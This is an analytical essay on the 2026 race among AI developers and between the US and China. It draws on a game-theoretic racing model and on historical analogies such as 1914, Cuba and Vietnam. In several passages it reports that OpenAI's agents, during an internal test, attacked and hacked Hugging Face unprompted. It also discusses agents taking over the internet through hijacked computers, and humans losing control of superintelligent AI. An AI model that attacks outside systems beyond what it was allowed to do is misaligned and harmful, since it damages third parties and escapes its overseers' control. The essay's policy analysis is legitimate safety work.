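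## The race among AI developers in 2026

Fear of a rival also affects the companies that build AI. In September 2026 the heads of several companies building the most capable models said publicly that AI development should slow down, but their companies went on releasing stronger models. They may have been sincere, because a chief executive can want every company to slow down and still expect to achieve nothing by slowing down alone.

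### The calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, before their employers spoke up, more than 1,100 people at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that calls for a pause had made little sense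 in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that democracies and their AI companies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could arrange alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, did not back it, and the US government dismissed the idea as a hoax.

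On 29 September President Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". That same day, OpenAI unveiled more capable and more independent products, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

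At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. He still opposed a general pause, which he called "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

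This time Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. More than 100 staff are moving to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

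Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that companies bend regulation to their own benefit, for instance by backing rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Anthropic does have an interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company was already winning the race, and a slowdown that applies to everyone benefits whoever is ahead. But parts of the plan don't fit the charge. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could be stricter. A company hoping for compliant regulators would normally want the opposite. The accord that Sacks praised is open to much the same objection, because it leaves the companies to police themselves. Karpf concludes that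 people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

### A model of racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the incentives of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

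A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by another team at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it cuts its precautions and wins.

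To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4. The follower could then win only by going below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2. Losing gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

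Neither team wants a disaster, and the leader would take every precaution if it had no rival. But if it insisted on a safety level of 0.6, the follower would win with just under 0.4, and the danger would be about the same as before. The danger in the model therefore comes from the competition itself, and a chief executive who believed the model would campaign for a slowdown but refuse to slow down first.

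The number of teams and what they know also affect the chance of disaster. The table gives this chance if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
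| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Greater hostility between teams makes each more willing to take risks.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information could also increase the danger. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level, 1/(*ne*) for *n* teams, or 1 if that is lower. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), so a weak team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to keep a chance of winning. It can be somewhat safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a team that sees it has a big lead can be careful and still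 win.

### What the model leaves out

These percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, a single race has one winner, and the losers' systems do no harm. In 2026 several companies run powerful systems at the same time, and any of them could have an accident. If each of five companies had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all five would avoid one would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

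The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader in the example could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Amodei has long hoped for something like this. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic's careful practices attract job candidates, who explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become interested in the same practices. The mechanism is plausible, but his account should be treated with caution because he is praising his own company. Investors did not obviously react badly to the November delay either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose on the news, though a share price can rise for many reasons.

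Other assumptions in the model may make the race look safer than it is. The teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, but real developers disagree about this. The most optimistic developer has the most reason to hurry. The model also assumes that a team that loses the race counts every disaster as a disaster for itself, but an actual company may put some of the risk on outsiders, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face.

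The teams choose once and cannot make agreements, so the model cannot be used to test whether an agreement would hold. But it shows that an agreement would have to change how much precautions set a team back, the size of the lead, or how much the teams fear each other's success.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

AI companies clearly compete for customers, staff and investors. It is less clear that the United States and China are racing, although American politicians often cite a race as a reason not to regulate. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Graham Allison, who warned in 1968 against treating a government as one person, has written that AI will be at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and that the United States can win.

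Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of an AI race. The most obvious is that the United States might lose it. Another is war. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance of power, and a state that sees its rival pulling ahead might attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they worry about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

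They worry most that humanity could lose control of an AI far more intelligent than people. A race leaves less time to learn how to control such systems, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model covers only loss of control, so even a correct estimate from it would leave out the risk of war.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes there is a race. The United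 States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some very capable chips to China.

This is decent evidence about what China says and does openly, but weaker evidence about what its government may be planning in secret. A government that had decided to race would have good reason to hide it.

### Two races against rivals who were not racing

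Twice in the twentieth century, American experts joined what they believed was a desperate race and were wrong about the rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, so there was reason to fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Roosevelt approved an American programme in October 1941, and in its peak year it took 0.4 per cent of national output. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a similar effort, which would have taken years and used men and materials needed for the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

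The second mistake was the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and launched the first satellite. American officials soon predicted that it would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks at RAND on the problem. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while the United States had about forty. The American build-up in response to the supposed gap left the Soviet Union behind, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

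As in the mobilisation game, a false belief about a rival can therefore lead to the same haste as a true one.

But people remember these two cases because the fear was false, so the cases cannot show how often such fears are false. American experts also made the opposite mistake when they predicted that the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. It needed four years. The choice to build an American bomb in 1941 was locally rational too, since even a modest chance that Hitler would have the only one was intolerable. Continuing in the same way after that danger had passed is harder to defend. For AI, this suggests that good intelligence about China's programme is very valuable, and that a government should decide beforehand what it would do if the intelligence showed no race.

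### The argument that nobody can win

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, accept that the two countries compete but deny that there is a race to win. They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race, and that a country could win a military contest permanently only by conquering the loser or crippling its research for good.

They also argue that a leading company helps its rivals catch up when it goes faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it built the model, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this with its models, using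 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

A few countries have kept a lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson think AI software is easier to copy, though the chips it runs on are also hard to copy.

Their argument has opposite effects on safety in the model. If a lead brings no lasting power, teams have less to fear from a rival's success, so enmity falls and safety rises. But if knowledge leaks quickly, leads are short and leave little room for caution. Commercial pressure also remains even if no lead lasts, because a company with a worse AI model loses customers this year even if it can catch up next year.

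Recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to their view. If a slightly better AI can build a much better one, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and chips and electricity would still be scarce. They published in May, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That is a big effect, but not a runaway process, and rivals with similar models may get a similar boost.

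### The case for racing

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much better argument for speed in 2024. He wanted the United States to get well ahead partly so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment and "cash in" some of its lead for extra safety work. He wrote that it could then press other countries to accept an international safety regime.

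The model partly supports him. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4, but a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. Fear of the rival may also be justified. If the first state to build superintelligence could use it to make a dictatorship permanent, it would matter which state that was. A careless country may also carry on if a careful one stops.

This argument works only if racing lengthens the lead, the leader uses that lead for safety work, and China does not respond with an attack or a crash programme of its own. Arbel and Tokson's evidence about leaks casts doubt on the first condition, and Rendall and colleagues doubt the other two. They do not see how Washington could force its terms on a nuclear-armed China without unacceptable harm, and they note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about keeping a superintelligent AI under control.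 They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

The second condition seems to me the model's most generous assumption. In the model, the leader always uses a longer lead to improve safety, but a government might prefer to use it to gain power.

Anthropic's delay is a small example of a company using part of its lead. Constantin reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it has given up nearly half of its lead. American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of a lead of that size.

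Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports protecting a lead, for instance with better security and limits on chip exports. But it is a poor reason to avoid safety rules, since in his view the lead is only useful if somebody eventually uses the time it provides to work on safety.

### What the proposed remedies would change

A waiting period before a company may use a new model for research slows recursive self-improvement directly, but the delay is shorter than the wait because the company can still use its old model. If research goes at speed *a* with the old model and *b* with the new one, a wait of *T* days delays progress by *T*(1 − *a*/*b*) days. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays progress by little more than one day, and a 90-day wait would delay it by about eight. If the new model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The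 wait therefore has the most effect when a new model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to examine it.

Fourteen days is still very short, and even over six generations of models, such waits would add up to at most 84 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the inadequacy of the offer nearly makes him speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where one should stop and not just slow down a little.

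A legal wait would change the incentives more than a voluntary one. It would delay every American frontier developer, so none would lose its place to another by being careful. But Anthropic's wait does not cover safety research, and work on understanding a model often helps to improve it, so somebody would have to decide which projects count as safety research. The law also would not bind Chinese companies, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep export controls.

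The US government already sees some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to top models up to 30 days before release. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. If every company has to wait for the same checks, none can get ahead by skipping them. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for companies to plan around the rules.

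Checks before release also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and recursive self-improvement also happens inside a company. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require risk assessments when training or internal use begins, and allow the government to block internal training.

Embedded evaluators would make promises easier to check. A company has more reason to keep to a waiting period if it can trust that its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic has given METR staff employee-like access and cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently but may have to accept redactions and requests for delay. Both companies agreed to the access voluntarily, and the evaluators can report a danger but cannot stop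 a test.

The model is a reason for evaluators to be careful about what they publish. News that a company has kept its safety promises can reassure its rivals, but the leader may cut corners if it learns that the company is just behind. Developers already learn a good deal about each other from released AI models, so evaluators would mostly add to what developers know about unreleased ones.

Only an agreement with China would deal with the fear that restraint in the United States would let China win the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. Governments would also have to accept intrusive monitoring. But neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, so each has a selfish reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. The United States similarly told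 the Soviet Union about its electronic warhead locks during the Cold War.

In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, it could help a government explain an accident, but it does not slow AI development. Limiting the speed of development would require both governments to prefer joint restraint to winning alone. They might well prefer restraint if they believed that nobody could control the winning AI, but they would have less reason to if they believed, as Trump says, that whoever wins AI wins.

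## What carries over from these cases to AI, and what does not

Leaders often base their beliefs about a rivalry on an earlier one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy was thinking about the outbreak of war in 1914, which probably helped to prevent another war. In 1965, some of the officials planning the war in Vietnam were thinking about the missile crisis, and this may have encouraged them to go to war. People who apply these cases to AI can also draw the wrong lesson from them.

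### From 1914 to Cuba to Vietnam

Earlier in 1962 Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Tuchman's book on the outbreak of the First World War. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that Kennedy insisted his aides read it and had copies sent to every American military base. In one of his favourite passages, one German statesman asks another how the war happened, and the other replies, "Ah, if only one knew." According to Library of America, which has republished Tuchman, Kennedy told his brother during the crisis that he would not let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. Library of America also quotes General Maxwell Taylor, who advised Kennedy during the crisis, as recalling that Kennedy used the book as evidence that generals tend to offer a single solution, which leaves politicians to choose between an inflexible war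 plan and doing nothing.

Many historians reject Tuchman's view of the mobilisation plans, so Kennedy may have drawn a useful lesson from doubtful history. He also had other reasons for caution. Dobbs points out that Kennedy had learned to distrust military assurances from commanding a patrol boat in the Second World War, and later from the Bay of Pigs. Much of the evidence that Tuchman's book influenced Kennedy comes from people close to him, who had reason to present him as wise.

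The link from Cuba to Vietnam rests on similar testimony. Cyrus Vance, deputy secretary of defense when the escalation began, said in an oral history (*Interview III*, 1970) that officials had seen the gradual use of force bring "a very successful result" in Cuba and expected the same in Vietnam. They assumed that rational people in Hanoi would respond to growing pressure by seeking a settlement. "We did not sufficiently understand the North Vietnamese," he added. Clark Clifford, who later succeeded McNamara, wrote much the same in his memoirs, and the historian Eliot Cohen argues that the success in Cuba made officials overconfident. Schelling also described force as a form of communication. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on Ellsberg's website, quotes him on the air strikes after the Tonkin Gulf reports: "that night's diplomacy was carried out principally by pilots, not speechwriters".

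Officials who drew this lesson relied on an incomplete story. Dobbs found that Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than a day before 24 October, when, in the popular account, Soviet and American ships came "eyeball to eyeball" and he blinked. Anyone unaware of the secret trade over Turkey would also credit military pressure alone for a result that took a concession. The demands were different too, since Khrushchev only had to bring weapons home, while Hanoi would have had to give up uniting its country.

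Cuba was probably not the main reason for the gradual approach. Vance also said that civilian officials feared a heavier attack would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war, and they would have feared that even without the missile crisis. His memory was not always reliable, as he warned the interviewer. In 1970, for example, he still believed there had been hard evidence of the second Tonkin attack. If Ellsberg was right that presidents escalated mainly to postpone defeat, they did not need much faith in gradual pressure to try it.

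### Munich and the decisions of 1965

An older memory also mattered, that of the 1938 Munich conference, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. On 21 July 1965 Ball argued against sending 100,000 troops to Vietnam, and Bundy, Rusk and McNamara each attacked his case. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

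Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study such remarks in *Analogies at War*. He describes an analogy as an inference that if events A and B share feature X, and A also had feature Y, then B will have Y too. Lodge saw Western indolence in both Munich and a withdrawal from Vietnam, and reasoned that because Munich had led to a world war, withdrawal would too. The inference is only as good as the link between X and Y, and Lodge's link was a guess. Khong (2021) points out in *Beware of Munich* that nobody knows whether a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler.

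Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. They use them to judge what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake and what is likely to work. He thinks three analogies can account for the American choices in Vietnam: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, the decisive French defeat of 1954. Lodge's remark is weak evidence that analogies shaped leaders' thinking, because he was trying to win an argument. Johnson's scribbled note to himself, "To give in = another Munich," is better evidence because he had nobody to persuade. He also disregarded repeated warnings from his old friend Senator Mike Mansfield that Vietnam was a different case.

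The mistake at Munich came partly from a lesson drawn from the First World War. British and French leaders in the 1930s thought that overreaction and rigid diplomacy had caused that war, so they tried to conciliate Germany. The memory of 1914 encouraged restraint towards both Hitler and, later, Khrushchev, with opposite results. Khrushchev was horrified by the prospect of war and wanted a way out, while Hitler used each concession to demand more. Before applying the lesson of 1914 to AI, a government would need other evidence about which kind of rival it faces.

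### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the simulated nuclear crises, because researchers wrote their rules and nobody had to live with the results.

| | Time to decide | Who decided | Knowledge of rivals | Options fixed by routine | Could a step be undone? | Did anyone foresee the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July 1914** | Weeks, then hours | Five great powers and Serbia | Saw preparations, misread intentions | Strongly from 29 July | Hardly, once Germany mobilised | Yes, several leaders |
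| **Cuba, 1962** | Thirteen days | Two leaders, and officers in the field | Poor on forces in and around Cuba | Strongly in the field, less in the White House | A blockade could, a nuclear attack could not | War, yes; most of the incidents, no |
| **Vietnam** | Years | Presidents and advisers, Hanoi, Saigon | Good forecasts, little used | Strongly in how to fight, less in whether to | Yes, at a growing cost | Yes, in estimates and war games |
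| **Tempe, 2018** | Months | One division of a company | No public evidence | Weakly; Uber had too few routines | Software settings could | Partly, from operators' phone use |
| **Hugging Face, 2026** | Days | One company, then its agents | No public evidence | No public evidence | The test could stop, the break-in could not be reversed | Disputed in court |
| **AI race, 2026** | Months between models | Several companies, two governments | Good on released models, poor on others | Weakly | A release can wait, but rivals cannot unlearn a method | Yes, the companies' own leaders |

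The timing of the AI race is more like that of Vietnam than that of the last days of July 1914, when governments had only hours to decide. Writers who compare AI with 1914 usually have those days in mind. AI developers take one step after another over months and years, and can see how one model behaves before they train the next. That is encouraging, but having more time does not guarantee that they will pay attention. In an interview that the National Security Archive published, McNamara recalled that he thought about nothing but Cuba for twelve days and did not go home, whereas he dealt with Vietnam for seven years while "doing a thousand other things".

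A crisis inside an AI company can still develop much faster than the race between companies. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face three days into their test, so a six-week pause between models would not have helped the people supervising the test.

In most of these cases someone foresaw the harm, at least in outline, so better forecasts alone would have prevented less than one might hope. A warning also has to reach someone with both the power and a reason to act. The palm-tree report apparently never reached Khrushchev. Humphrey's memorandum did reach Johnson, but it got Humphrey shut out of the discussions.

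### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison compared AI with nuclear weapons, the technology behind the Cuban crisis. They thought the nuclear era offered the best guidance available, but warned that "history is not a cookbook".

One difference is that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI. Kissinger and Allison expected these companies to give too little weight to national interests as they competed. A year later, Allison's *The National Insecurity of AI* argued that the differences from nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. He thought the US government was unlikely to limit AI any better than it had limited social media unless there was a catastrophe. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 makes that prediction look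 too pessimistic. Government ownership did not prevent accidents in 1962. But once McNamara learned that a U-2 was over Siberia, he could cancel the remaining polar flights, whereas nobody has that kind of authority over every frontier AI developer.

Another difference, though one that is easy to exaggerate, is that missiles are physical objects that a rival can count, while AI is software. The United States could not count Soviet missiles until spy satellites were invented. According to Ellsberg's memoir, the Army and Navy put the number of long-range missiles at about 40 and the Air Force as high as 1,000, when there were four. The Air Force stood to gain a larger budget from a higher number, as Allison's Model III would suggest. AI also depends on chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, though a count would not show how well a company tests its models.

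Kissinger and Allison also argued that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. The superpowers signed their first treaty limiting missile launchers in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, and did not sign one reducing the number of launchers until 1991. This makes formal arms control a poor model for AI, but smaller measures took much less time. The hotline was in place within a year of the Cuban crisis.

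"The Path to AI Arms Control" concludes from the nuclear record that proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a world authority would fail. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to the United Nations if every other country agreed not to build any, and the Soviet Union refused. The article adds that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use against its survival. But in 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to renounce a weapon that only the Americans knew how to build. Two countries that are closer to equal might see a similar offer differently, and the superpowers did later agree to limit missile defences. The record is strong evidence against expecting one side to renounce AI, but weaker evidence against joint limits.

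AI can take part in decisions, which a missile or a railway cannot do. A timetable could only limit the Kaiser's choices, but a language model can draft the options, and OpenAI's agents chose to attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. Glaeser thinks that using AI in military command would only move the problem of control, because the system would depend on algorithms built from past experience. People have the same weakness. The Soviet officers who shot down Anderson's plane were acting on a long-rehearsed assumption that bombers follow reconnaissance aircraft. But officers differ from one another, so Arkhipov could calm Savitsky, while copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

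### Whether the present resembles 1914

Odd Arne Westad, a Cold War historian at Yale, thinks the years before 1914 are a better guide to the present than the Cold War. Asian Century Institute's *2026 looks awfully like 1914* (2026) reviews his book *The Coming Storm*. Westad sees China challenging the United States as Germany once challenged Britain. In both periods the leading power lost faith in free trade and turned to tariffs, a rich elite pulled away from everyone else, and technology changed quickly. He also sees several great powers, without the Cold War's sharp ideological division.

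Westad thinks these conditions made it harder to step back once a crisis came, but did not push the world into war. His claim is sensible, because much the same conditions existed in 1912, when a Balkan crisis passed without a general war. They may help us judge how dangerous a crisis over Taiwan would be, but not whether one will happen. We can also learn little from them about AI itself, except that American and Chinese developers would be working during such a crisis.

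Westad accepts that there are now nuclear weapons to deter war and international organisations to manage disputes, and that everyone knows how 1914 ended. He thinks this knowledge ought to protect us. It seems to have helped Kennedy, but leaders in the 1930s had it too, and they acted on it at Munich. Westad also proposes terms for the Taiwan dispute itself. The United States would declare that it will never support Taiwanese independence, and China would declare that it will not use force unless Taiwan declares independence. Comparable terms for Serbia came too late in July 1914.

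### When to draw the lessons

Glaeser doubts that comparisons across such long periods can guide policy in detail, because institutions keep changing. He recommends a thorough debriefing soon after any important failure, success or near miss. He wants investigators to ask which arrangements made the event more or less likely and which of those could be changed, and to spend less effort praising or blaming individuals. If he is right, AI developers could learn more from the attack on Hugging Face than from the Cuban crisis.

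Dobbs gives nearly the opposite advice. He tells future presidents to wait for the full story, since the first accounts of any crisis are almost always unreliable. By his estimate, less than half of the American records on the missile crisis were public in 2008. Later evidence contradicted several of the best stories in Allison's 1968 paper, which supports Dobbs's advice.

Lessons drawn soon after an event can be reliable if investigators can obtain the records. The NTSB published its account of the Tempe crash the year after the crash, including faults in Uber's supervision that the company would not have publicized. Wijk and colleagues were even quicker at OpenAI, but they had much narrower access. An AI developer would learn more from an inquiry with access like the NTSB's than from another comparison with 1914.

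### Cases chosen because they went badly

A common objection to this kind of history is that writers choose disasters and then find causes in them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on thirteen risks from superintelligent AI, does this openly, listing for each risk cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm, from the Spanish conquest of Mexico to cancer. Such a list cannot show how often the pattern ends harmlessly.

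Studying only the crises that led to war cannot show whether rigid military plans make war more likely. Suppose that historians find such plans in eight of ten crises that led to war. If 80 out of 100 peaceful crises also involved rigid plans, then war followed 9 per cent of the crises with them (8 of 88) and 9 per cent of those without (2 of 22), so the plans would make no difference. If only 20 of the peaceful crises had involved rigid plans, the same ten wars would give rates of 29 per cent with them (8 of 28) and 2 per cent without (2 of 82).

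Adding cases that ended well partly corrects the bias of studying only disasters. The Cuban crisis avoided war, the Balkan crisis of 1912 stayed local, and Eisenhower kept American troops out of Vietnam in 1954. In each case a leader who had the power to say no did so, which suggests that leaders under structural pressure have more choice than the disasters alone would imply. But even with these additions, the full set is only a handful of cases that people remember because they were dramatic. It shows that sensible people can produce a disaster together, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI companies will do so.

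### Structure and responsibility

Other critics complain that structural explanations excuse the people responsible. Fischer blamed German leaders for 1914, and Logevall and McMaster blamed Johnson and his advisers for Vietnam. Dobbs includes "Character counts" among his lessons from Cuba, citing Robert Kennedy's belief that the world would very likely have gone to war if any of half a dozen of the president's advisers had been president. The recordings suggest that Robert Kennedy might have been one of those advisers.

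Glaeser reports that on the eve of the blockade, the Kennedy brothers agreed that Congress would have impeached the president if he had done nothing about the missiles. Glaeser attributes this fear to American electoral politics, in which both parties competed to sound tough on communism. The pressure was real, but Kennedy had helped to create it. In the 1960 campaign he attacked the Republicans for losing Cuba and for allowing a missile gap, and he kept mentioning the gap after the Defense Department had told him there was none.

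Leaders can therefore be responsible for the structure as well as for what they do within it. The German officers who stopped updating the eastern plan limited the Kaiser's options a year later, and the managers who put one operator in each Uber car made a moment's inattention far more dangerous. An AI executive who says that competition leaves no choice can likewise be responsible if the company helped create that pressure, by lobbying against rules that would also bind its rivals or by exaggerating a race with China that may not exist.

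### Analogies that fit anything

The hardest objection to answer is that history offers a precedent for almost any policy. Someone who wants to slow AI down can cite the mobilisations of 1914, and someone who wants to speed it up can cite the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In 1965 American officials could cite either Munich or Dien Bien Phu, and most chose the one that supported what they already wanted to do.

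Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* explains that Ernest May and Richard Neustadt, who taught officials how to use history, advised them to look for crucial differences as well as similarities. This is good advice, but two people can follow it and still disagree about which differences are crucial.

Attempts to draw more exact lessons have had mixed results. One writer on AI safety studied the strategists at RAND and other Cold War officials, looking for specific errors of reasoning that people working on catastrophic risks could train themselves to avoid, but found less than hoped. One good story came from Ellsberg. When satellites showed that the missile gap did not exist, most of his colleagues at RAND went on studying how to protect American bombers from a surprise attack. Even that lesson is open to dispute, because the Soviet Union also had submarines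 with missiles and soon built a large force of long-range missiles. The strategists may have been stubborn, or they may have been preparing for a real threat a few years early.

An analogy is more useful if the person making it says beforehand what would count against it. If AI developers are in something like the mobilisation game, we would expect a company to cut its testing time when it learns that a rival is about to release a similar model, and to test for longer when it can verify that its rivals are waiting too. If testing times were unrelated to what companies knew about their rivals, the comparison with 1914 would be wrong on its most important point. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could begin to collect the dates needed to check this.
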